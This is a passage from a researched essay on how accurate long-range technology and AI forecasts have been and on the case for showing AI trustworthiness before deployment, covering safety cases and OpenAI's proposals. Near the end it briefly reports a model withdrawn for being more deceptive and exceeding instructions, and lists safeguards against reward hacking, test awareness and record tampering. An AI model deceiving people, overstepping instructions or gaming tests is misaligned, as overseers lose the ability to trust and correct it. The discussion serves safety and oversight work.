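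Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, then led a larger study of forecasts of ten years or more. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) examined 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. The forecasts covered population, the economy, energy, natural resources and the environment as well as technology. Her team could determine the outcomes of only 435.

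A forecast counted as a success if the event occurred within 30% of the predicted wait. For example, a 1990 forecast that an event would happen in 2000 succeeded if it happened between 1997 and 2003. A fifty-year forecast made in 2026 would succeed if the event happened between 2061 and 2091. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each. Its last column covers only events that had happened.

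| Method | Forecasts checked | Successful | Average error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending numerical trends | 80 | 48% | 5.4 |
| Extending trends by judgement | 37 | 41% | 7.3 |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 5.0 |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% | 6.7 |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% | 10.1 |

This counts against surveys of AI researchers, which also rely on expert judgment. However, nearly all of the expert forecasts behind the 16% figure came from a single 1964 RAND study, so the figure may reflect that study more than experts in general.

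Unlike Fye and colleagues, Mullins found that the success rate did not fall for longer forecasts. It was 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for those of 11 to 20 years, and 36% for longer ones. Because the rule allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year forecast, these similar rates suggest that errors grow roughly in proportion to the length of the forecast.

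Both studies concluded that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. In Mullins's data, the events that happened came on average about a year before the predicted date, and those predicted by experts came about six years before it. But this comparison leaves out predicted events that haven't happened. Only 236 of the 423 forecasts in her statistical analysis have a date of arrival. Many of the other 187 were probably wrong about a quantity, such as the size of an economy. The rest include forecasts of technologies that still don't exist, which were too early by an amount nobody can yet measure. Forecasts were therefore too early more often than the comparison shows.

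### Political and economic forecasts

Long-range forecasts in other fields have sometimes done better. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examines forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group also estimated the chance that various borders would change. All of these periods had ended by 2022.

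Tetlock and his co-authors scored each answer by the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. Specialists averaged 0.034 on nuclear weapons, compared with 0.057 for the others. On borders, the two groups scored about the same (0.097 for specialists and 0.092 for the others). Accuracy fell as the forecasts looked further ahead, two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons. Even on borders, both groups did better than someone who knew what share of countries would see a border change and gave every country that share as its probability.

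So forecasts 25 years ahead can contain information, and whether expertise helps depends on the subject. But the evidence is thin, because only four of the 1988 forecasters were nuclear specialists, and Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose events that change slowly and have known warning signs. For example, it was already obvious in 1997 that Pakistan was more likely than Iceland to test a nuclear bomb.

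People who don't do the calculation tend to underestimate how quickly a small yearly risk builds up. If nuclear war has a 1% chance of happening each year, independently of other years, its chance over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The same calculation applies to AGI. If AGI had a constant yearly chance of arriving and a median wait of fifty years, that chance would be 1.4%, since 0.986⁵⁰ is about one half, and the chance within ten years would be 13%. Someone who says "fifty years" and treats the next decade as safe either expects the yearly chance to rise later or hasn't calculated the ten-year chance.

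Lunsford and West (2021) tested fifty-year economic forecasts in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* by applying statistical models to old data from many countries and comparing the results with later data. For economic growth, inflation and growth in labour productivity, several models produced ranges meant to contain the true figure 68% of the time, and in the typical country they did so about that often. Forecasters can therefore sometimes estimate the uncertainty of a fifty-year forecast accurately. But these models relied on long records of the quantity being forecast, which don't exist for AGI.

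### Past dates for AI

The most cited collection of AI predictions is *How we're predicting AI–or failing to* (Armstrong and Sotala 2015, first published in 2012). Armstrong and Sotala gathered 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that the most common ones put it 15 to 25 years away. That meant 1975 to 1985 for a prediction made in 1960, and 2015 to 2025 for one made in 2000. Twenty years may be a convenient answer because it is soon enough to interest an audience but far enough away that the forecaster will rarely have to explain a failure.

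Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that this finding came from a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their published data didn't divide people into experts and non-experts, and the analysis had instead used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a date. Their paper therefore provides no evidence either way about whether AI researchers have special knowledge of timelines. The mistake doesn't affect the clustering of predictions at 15 to 25 years.

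The 95 predictions are also a small part of the total. Around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI existed by 2018, according to an AI Impacts count that Zhang and colleagues cite. People who expected AI in 2150 also had less reason to publish a date than people who expected it soon. MIRI, an AI research institute where Sotala worked, found that most early surveys had strong sampling bias too.

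A deeper problem with any such collection is that it can't show which forecasts were too late before AGI arrives. Unless AGI already exists, every forecast whose date has passed was too early. If AGI arrives in 2030, all the forecasts of 2060 or 2100 will turn out to have been too late. Until AGI arrives, the record will make forecasters look more optimistic than they were.

Case studies help explain how people go wrong but, like Wright's remark, they can't show how often. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analyses five cases. One is the plan for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, whose organisers expected ten people to make significant progress in one summer. Another is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of the optimism that followed.

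### Why so few forecasts can be scored

The funder of Mullins's study learned less from it than hoped. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) concludes that we can learn little from past forecasting exercises about how accurate long-range forecasts can be.

Vague wording is the most obvious obstacle to checking forecasts. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is easy to check, but the 1964 RAND study predicted that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that could only pass IQ tests would count, or one that could only beat people at chess. Even Turing's careful forecast has this problem. Under Mullins's rule, he was right if a machine met his standard between 1985 and 2015. The forecast succeeded if Eugene Goostman met that standard, and failed if GPT-4.5 was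 the first machine to do so.

Forecasters also rarely say how confident they are. If half of someone's predictions come true, they were well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but very overconfident if they gave each one 90%. A single AGI forecast can't be scored this way. If a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2076 and it arrives in 2060, the forecast was neither right nor wrong, and we could judge it only alongside many other forecasts by the same person.

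Success rates also depend on how hard the forecasts were. Mullins calculated that random guessing would succeed 21% of the time and concluded that every forecasting method did better. Her data don't support this for experts, who succeeded 17% of the time after she removed a few extreme errors. Her test could only have shown that a method was worse than guessing, and failing to show that isn't evidence that the method was better. Extending numerical trends, by contrast, succeeded more than twice as often as guessing. Muehlhauser doesn't find the random-guess comparisons in either Mullins's or Fye's study convincing, and a fairer comparison would be with a quick estimate by an informed person at the time.

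Scoring a forecast against a single deadline can also penalize near misses too heavily. If a forecaster gave AGI a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2076 and it arrived a week later, the score would be very bad, though few people would call the forecast poor. Zhang and colleagues point out that a full probability curve avoids this problem. Tetlock and colleagues rescored their forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had built a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

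Few fifty-year technology forecasts have been resolved. None of the forecasts in Mullins's statistical analysis ran longer than 36 years, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. Many forecasting exercises also had no plan to check the results, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard.

### An error range for 2076

Mullins's success rates can still give a rough idea of how wide a fifty-year forecast should be. Let *T* be the true wait in years, and suppose that it is as likely to be half the predicted wait as double it. A simple way to express this is to assume that ln(*T*/50) follows a bell curve centred on zero with a spread of σ. We can then choose σ so that the chance of *T* falling within 30% of fifty years matches the success rate in the data:

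P(0.7 < T/50 < 1.3) = success rate

For all forecasts longer than twenty years, the rate was 36%, which gives a σ of about 0.66. For expert judgement it was 16%, which gives about 1.5. Starting from 2026, the results are:

| | Using all long forecasts | Using expert forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Middle half of outcomes | 2058 to 2104 | 2044 to 2163 |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 14% |
| Chance of AGI by 2051 | 15% | 32% |
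| Chance of no AGI by 2126 | 15% | 32% |

The first column is probably too narrow for AGI, because it includes forecasts of population and other quantities that change smoothly. The second is based on 61 forecasts, nearly all from one study, but those forecasts were judgements, as are most fifty-year dates for AGI. Both columns depend on the untested assumption that errors keep growing in proportion to the length of the forecast beyond 36 years. On this evidence, someone who forecasts AGI for 2076 should allow at least an even chance that it arrives before 2058 or after 2104, and should hesitate to rule out its arrival in the next ten years.

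Technology in general has shown a slight tendency to arrive later than forecast, since more than half of Kahn and Wiener's innovations failed to appear on time and some of the technologies in Mullins's sample still don't exist. But those lists came from people who expected a great deal of change. Correcting for their optimism makes sense for someone who expects AGI in five years, and much less for someone who has already chosen a late date, as Wright did for flight in 1901. For a fifty-year estimate, the record is a good reason to widen the range around the median, but not to move the median in either direction.

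## How AI forecasts made since 2016 have scored

The groups that publish AGI dates have also predicted smaller developments, such as test scores, company revenues and when AI will be able to do particular tasks. Enough of the dates for these smaller predictions have passed to show how far off the forecasts were, and in which direction.

### The 32 milestones

In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a high-school history essay. In June 2023, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander graded their answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* and judged them "just right" overall.

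For each milestone, he compared the year AI first reached it with the median year researchers had given for a 50% chance. If the medians were good, AI should reach about as many milestones early as late, and he counted six of each. Only the *Angry Birds* milestone fell outside the range between the researchers' 10% and 90% years, because AI still couldn't beat the video game's best human players.

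AI Impacts repeated the questions in summer 2022, mostly with different researchers. These are some of the answers from both rounds:

| Milestone | Median in 2016 | Median in 2022 | Reached, according to Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
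| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best *Angry Birds* players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by June 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |
| Prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | Not by June 2023 |

Alexander admits that the grading is subjective, and his count of six early and six late is less reliable than it seems. By the dates he lists, eight milestones were late, including five that AI still hadn't reached after the predicted year. Two of the six he counts as early, transcribing speech in varied accents and reconstructing a scene from a video, appear in his later tables as not yet achieved. Without those two, four were early and eight were late, which would suggest the researchers of 2016 were somewhat too optimistic. Half the list had also neither happened nor clearly come due, and that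 half included the hardest milestones, where the largest errors were still possible.

The 2022 round did far worse. By June 2023, AI had reached nine of the 32 milestones, eight of them before the year by which researchers had given them a 10% chance of being reached. If those forecasts were right, only about three of the 32 should ever arrive that early. All nine also came before their median year, but this means little because every median was 2024 or later, so no milestone could yet have been late.

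AI had already reached some of the milestones that AI Impacts asked researchers about. A program had beaten professional poker players in 2019, but the median forecast for that milestone was 2027. Respondents may have assumed they had misunderstood a question about something already done, so Alexander looked separately at five milestones that ChatGPT met three months after the survey. The researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years.

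He suspects that people pick a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. Charles Platt observed that forecasts always seem to put human-level AI about thirty years away. If researchers always say "six years" for a fairly hard problem, they will look prescient when it takes seven and foolish when it takes one. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical milestone date moved three years later, half as far as it would have moved if researchers had kept giving the same number of years. Luck may therefore explain much of the first round's good score.

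Researchers did respond once ChatGPT was out, and the HLMI and FAOL dates both moved much earlier in the 2023 round.

### Panels and test scores

Experienced forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI progress. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants underestimated AI's scores on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and superforecasters underestimated AI progress most, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's analysis of questions that had resolved by mid-2025. According to Murphy and colleagues, superforecasters have remained accurate on geopolitics over several years, but that accuracy evidently didn't carry over to these questions.

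Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. Respondents to Epoch AI's survey gave a median forecast of 40% for the best score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and the result was 40.7%. They underestimated the best scores on simple computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual) and on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low. They overestimated the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test (88% forecast, 81% actual).

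The LEAP panel has done worse on questions about the end of 2026, and by the autumn AI had already passed its forecasts on several of them. The fullest comparison is Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd joined the panel in August 2025, so he is scoring his own forecasts among others, and in March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. The table combines his figures with the institute's.

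| Measure | Panel's forecast | Todd's forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Mostly below Todd's | 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Well below Todd's on average | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 6 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
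| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $225 billion, for frontier AI companies | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | About 4% | – | 5.7% |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. His own two clear misses were his forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, which were both far too low. He thinks only his revenue forecast may prove too high.

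The groups fell in a different order on time horizons, where the superforecasters' median was slightly above the experts'. The Forecasting Research Institute began asking that question on 20 April 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of just over three hours, about what the panel had forecast for the end of the year. If the record had doubled every seven months, METR's original long-run estimate, it would have reached about 3.5 hours by the end of the year, almost exactly what the experts and superforecasters predicted. If it had doubled every four months, it would have reached 6.4 hours, close to Todd's answer.

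Todd made a similar mistake in his earlier forecasts. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend of 2024 would last, so he often chose a value halfway between the fast and slow trends, but the fast one continued. He also read test scores on the wrong scale. When AI improves exponentially, going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score that doubles is a sign of much larger gains to come, though this pattern can't continue near 100%.

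### A thirty-year forecast in mathematics

The largest miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. Todd, answering a similar question for LEAP, gave a 7% chance of success by the end of 2027.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed becoming infinite at some point. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an internal AI system's proof that this can happen. OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every logical step.

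By early December 2026, the proof had passed that software check, but mathematicians had not fully validated it and the Clay Institute had not accepted it. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026 still refers to "claims" that the problem has been settled. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which relays a BBC report from the same month, says that people had not verified the proof as confidently as a later proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

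The paper and the code contain different arguments, which is part of the difficulty. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared them line by line in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026). At one point the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the nearest result in the code needs five. At another, both the bound and the method of proving it differ. The code can therefore establish the theorem without showing that the written proof is right. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

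Mathematicians also disagree about how much OpenAI's proof matters. It applies a specially designed external force to the fluid. The official problem statement allows this, but most experts wanted an answer without such a force. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that three mathematicians soon proved that the method can't work without the force.

Later results make the 2054 forecast hard to defend even if OpenAI's proof fails. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and is probably the most famous problem in mathematics. He worked with Anthropic's model Claude, and no human yet fully understands the proof. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and on 21 November two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified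 both the statement and the proof, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster also claimed a Navier–Stokes result without an external force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) notes that the proof depends on a numerical certificate that had not been released by late November.

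The survey respondents thus expected to wait thirty years for the event, which seems to have come in less than two. In the 2016 survey, the median forecast for AI proving theorems worthy of top journals was 2066, fifty years ahead, and AI appears to have proved such theorems within ten. Whether it has met that milestone depends on how much human guidance the wording allows. Even so, this is one of the few fifty-year estimates about AI that already look badly wrong.

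Other groups gave the event a better chance. The Metaculus question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) stood at 38% in November 2025. LEAP's experts and superforecasters both gave about a 20% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he went as high as 40%. Demis Hassabis said at the start of 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving one. He was nearly right about the timing, but another company solved one first.

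LEAP's rules for this question could still make the low forecasts look accurate. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognizes the solution, which requires publication, a further two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute took seven years to recognize the solution to the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem already settled under these rules. If it takes as long again, the question will resolve "no" for 2030 even if AI solved a problem in 2026. Some panelists may have given low probabilities because of the rules, not because they doubted the technology.

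After the September announcement, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

### How closely events have followed *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, erred in the opposite direction. It describes AI taking over programming and then advancing to superintelligence during 2027, and it includes many numerical predictions for the months before that. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own predictions with a "pace multiplier", where 1 means that reality is moving as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast.

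OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario appeared. In the scenario, the leading companies were worth $500 billion two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after six months, so its valuation grew at about one third of the predicted pace. Its revenue, however, reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65%. Their preliminary figure in July, based on more data, was about 75%. In October, Todd gave 70–90%, drawing on a later update from the same group.

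These percentages depend on how the graders combine the predictions. The 65% comes from averaging by category. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%, although Lifland and Kokotajlo think this method is worse. The input for METR's 80% time horizon also depends on which version of their own forecast they use. The horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of the scenario's central model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

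If the pace stayed at 65%, the events set in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 90%, from about March 2027 to April 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly, and with that adjustment the February figure gave mid-2028 to mid-2030. The graded predictions cover only the run-up to superintelligence, so the multiplier is not evidence of whether it will follow at all. A pace below 100% also doesn't prove that the forecasters were too optimistic, because the scenario described the single course of events they thought most likely, and their median dates were later.

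### Individual predictions

The bold claims of well-known people have a worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11 of them, five of which had reached their deadlines by September 2026. Of those five, only the prediction that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. Eliezer Yudkowsky had taken that side of a bet with Paul Christiano.

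The oldest failed forecast is from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and there is still a shortage. The AI Forecast Ledger grades the claim on employment, which tests Hinton's advice more directly than his prediction, because software could beat radiologists at reading certain scans while hospitals still needed more radiologists.

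Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 also failed. So did Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code that year, though it is hard to grade without knowing whose code it covers, since an AI company could pass 90% long before other employers.

Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 counts as another miss. But *AI 2027* predicted that coding agents would work "more like employees" in 2025, and Lifland and Kokotajlo graded that as fairly accurate. The two predictions are so similar that the verdicts probably differ mostly because the graders used different standards.

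A score of one in five is weak evidence about forecasters in general, because the site deliberately collects the loudest claims, which tend to be extreme. Todd suggests a rule of thumb that whatever company leaders expect in six months will take six to 18 months. By that rule, their dates are too early by a factor of up to three. That is a serious error for anyone planning next year's budget, but it would stretch a five-year forecast of AGI to at most 15 years, well short of fifty.

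### Why tests and the economy moved at different speeds

Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have little effect on national output or total employment by now, and Todd reports that no large effect has appeared. This is consistent with the surge in test scores, because a test measures whether AI can do a task under good conditions, while output depends on how many people use AI, for what share of their work, and how much it helps.

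If AI helps with 5.7% of work tasks, the figure for the end of 2025, and saves a quarter of the time on each, it saves 1.4% of total working time. Spread over three years, that is less than half a percent a year, which would be hard to distinguish from normal economic fluctuations. These numbers could stay the same even if a model doubled its score on a mathematics test.

Employment may not fall even in jobs that AI affects. A radiologist who reads scans faster can see more patients, and radiologists also do work that no scan-reading test covers.

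AI companies' revenue grew faster than most people predicted, so the dividing line isn't simply between technology and economics. But $100 billion a year is only 0.5% of the $20 trillion that Erdil estimated the world pays for work that people can do remotely. Revenue can therefore exceed every forecast for several years before it becomes large relative to the economy.

The pattern also appeared in an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, which its author says was not thoroughly checked, found that forecasters underestimated progress on tests but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Someone who raises all their AI forecasts because the forecasts of test scores were too low could easily overestimate the other measures.

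However, the correct forecast about the economy isn't evidence for late AGI dates over early ones, because people who expected AGI by 2030 and people who expected it in 2076 mostly agreed that 2026 would look normal.

### From eighteen months to fifty years

For the same reason, the test scores are weaker evidence for early dates than they may seem. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to a fast view, in which AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2040, and a slow view, in which it has a 10% chance. Her overall probability is 45%. If the recent scores were twice as likely under the fast view as under the slow one, her probability should rise to 57%. If they were ten times as likely, it should rise to 74%. The right figure depends on how unlikely rapid progress on tests was under the slow view, and many people who hold that view never made a prediction about tests.

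FrontierMath scores, LiveCodeBench Pro scores and time horizons all rose faster than expected, largely because one trend continued when forecasters thought it might slow down. These three misses are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to three, and the trend could still slow in 2028 or 2035.

AI Impacts' first two survey rounds show the risk of relying on a short record. In 2022, a reader could have looked back at how the 2016 forecasts had done over six years and reasonably trusted the next answers from the same field. Within months, those answers proved far too slow. A forecaster who has done well since early 2025 has a much shorter record, covering 3% of a fifty-year period.

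Still, most of the errors were forecasts that came out too late, so people who relied on the 2054 date for mathematics, or who expect AGI late because they thought AI would long remain bad at such problems, now have reason to move their dates earlier. The adjustment should be smaller for physical work, where some forecasts were too early. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021. It still couldn't in June 2023, although by then it could write history essays, as forecast.

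## The argument that trust must be built before deployment

Forecasts of AI have missed by decades in both directions, so some researchers would rather set conditions for releasing AGI than argue about its date. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People should rely on an AI system only as far as evidence shows that it deserves reliance.
2. For a general system, that evidence takes time to gather, and someone other than the developer has to check it.
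3. If people rely on a general system that doesn't deserve it, the harm may be widespread or irreversible.
4. Developers should therefore not deploy such a system until the evidence exists.

Relying on evidence makes sense for any tool. People who step into a lift rely on an inspector to have examined the cable. A general system needs far more evidence than a lift or narrow AI. An engineer can test a chess program by having it play chess, but nobody can list all the jobs people will give AGI. A badly wired toaster may burn down one kitchen before the manufacturer recalls the others, but every copy of an AI model has the same faults, so millions of people could run into one of them on the same day.

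Someone can accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion by denying one of the unstated assumptions it depends on: that harm begins with deployment, that no smaller or safer use could supply the evidence, that the losses from waiting are smaller than the harm it prevents, and that other developers will wait too.

### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill separates trust, which people give or withhold, from trustworthiness, which a person or institution has or lacks. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she calls the common aim of having more trust misconceived. People should instead base their trust on trustworthiness. Investors trusted the fraudster Bernie Madoff for almost two decades, and more trust would only have increased their losses. An AI company could likewise win trust through advertising or convenience without giving anyone a good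 reason to rely on its product. The argument that trust must be built before deployment is therefore about showing trustworthiness, although people usually state it in terms of trust.

O'Neill and Bardrick (2017), in *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency*, list honesty, competence and reliability as the qualities to look for. With AI, people have to look for them in the system, its developer and its regulator. A hospital deciding whether to let an AI system choose treatments needs to know how often the system makes mistakes and whether it will behave the same way next year. Most of that information comes from the developer, so the hospital must also judge whether the developer reports bad results. It probably can't do that alone, so it depends on a regulator competent enough to notice when a result is missing.

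In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled a planned release because its own tests showed that the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed its instructions, as thezvi recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. This is a reason to trust OpenAI's testing more, but the model less.

Opinion polls measure trust, so they can't show whether anything deserves it. O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, discusses a 2007 British poll in which 90% of people said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. Such answers express attitudes towards a whole profession, so they don't help a patient decide whether to trust a particular doctor about a particular operation.

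The same limits apply to polls about AI. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI, the lowest share in any country surveyed. Worldwide, people trust the European Union more than the United States or China to regulate AI effectively. Among American experts, 73% think AI will be good for the job market, compared with 23% of the public. None of these figures measures how reliable an AI system is. But the 31% figure suggests that a safety certificate from the American government might not reassure many Americans, even if it were accurate.

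People also use AI without necessarily trusting it. According to the same report, generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. *The Trust Ceiling*, by williamtp, describes how people can rely on algorithms too little or too much. They may abandon an algorithm after seeing it make one mistake, but once they are used to it, they tend to stop checking its answers. Neural networks are especially hard to check because they can fail at tasks that look trivial and succeed at hard ones, so people don't know where to look for mistakes. williamtp founded a company that is developing an alternative, which gives him a commercial interest in this criticism.

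Publishing more or better evidence about AI won't necessarily increase public trust. O'Neill and Bardrick point out that people may be unable to understand or assess what an institution discloses, and O'Neill notes that public trust declined over the same decades in which institutions became more accountable. Requiring public trust before deployment could therefore block a safe system indefinitely, although requiring only trustworthiness could allow a release that most people oppose.

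### What must come before release

Stuart Russell compares AI with nuclear power, air travel and medicines, where a company has to show that a product is safe before selling it. In a February 2026 Hindustan Times interview, *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away*, he proposed that AI developers should have to show that their systems won't cross certain "red lines". He rejects the claim that regulation holds back innovation, and argues that failures do more damage to progress, as the Chernobyl disaster did to nuclear power and the crashes of early jets did to aviation.

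The history of jets also counts against a strict version of the argument, because airlines were carrying passengers before engineers understood why some of those aircraft broke apart. Much of the evidence used to make flying safe today came from accidents. Russell could reply that investigators can learn from a crash because the damage is limited to one aircraft, while the damage from a serious AGI failure might not be so contained.

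Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, in *Rebooting AI* (2019), are more concerned with how AI works. They argue that people should not depend on AI until it has common sense and a real understanding of the world, because it fails on unfamiliar problems, a weakness Marcus has long criticised. They also want AI developers to follow ordinary engineering practices, such as including backups and safety margins. Passing a set of tests wouldn't satisfy them if the system lacked this understanding of the world. Their version of the argument therefore depends unusually heavily on a theory of intelligence, and a developer who rejected that theory could still accept Russell's red lines.

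The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The second condition is about public trust, which can't show that a system is trustworthy, but people may have a right to refuse a risk even when experts think it small. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI similarly thinks any decision to proceed with AI that improves itself without human involvement must depend on human control and "informed democratic choices".

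A safety case is a more detailed way to present the evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For example, a developer might claim that customers can't use a model to break into a power grid. The developer would split that claim into smaller ones, for instance that the model refuses such requests and that a monitor catches any it accepts, and attach test results to each. A reviewer could then look for a claim without evidence, or a way into the grid that the developer hadn't considered.

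*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes how a developer can argue that a model is safe. If the model is fairly weak, the developer can argue that it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. If it is more capable, the developer has to argue that safeguards would prevent the harm or that the model wouldn't use its abilities to cause it. AGI is very unlikely to be too weak to cause a catastrophe, so its safety case would have to rest on these harder arguments. In 2024 the methods for making any of these arguments were still at an early stage.

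In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. The guidelines cover how developers train the model to behave as intended, how they contain it, and how they monitor it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the details:

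- Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, and should penalise attempts to exploit the test environment.
- They should track whether the model recognises that someone is testing it, and set a level at which this blocks further progress.
- They should store records of its actions where nobody, including the model, can alter them.
- A monitor should be able to pause a run automatically and alert a member of staff.

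These guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. They don't cover use inside the company or by customers, so they aren't a safety case for deployment.

On 30 November, OpenAI went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each capability threshold, and the limits could rise as safeguards improved. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

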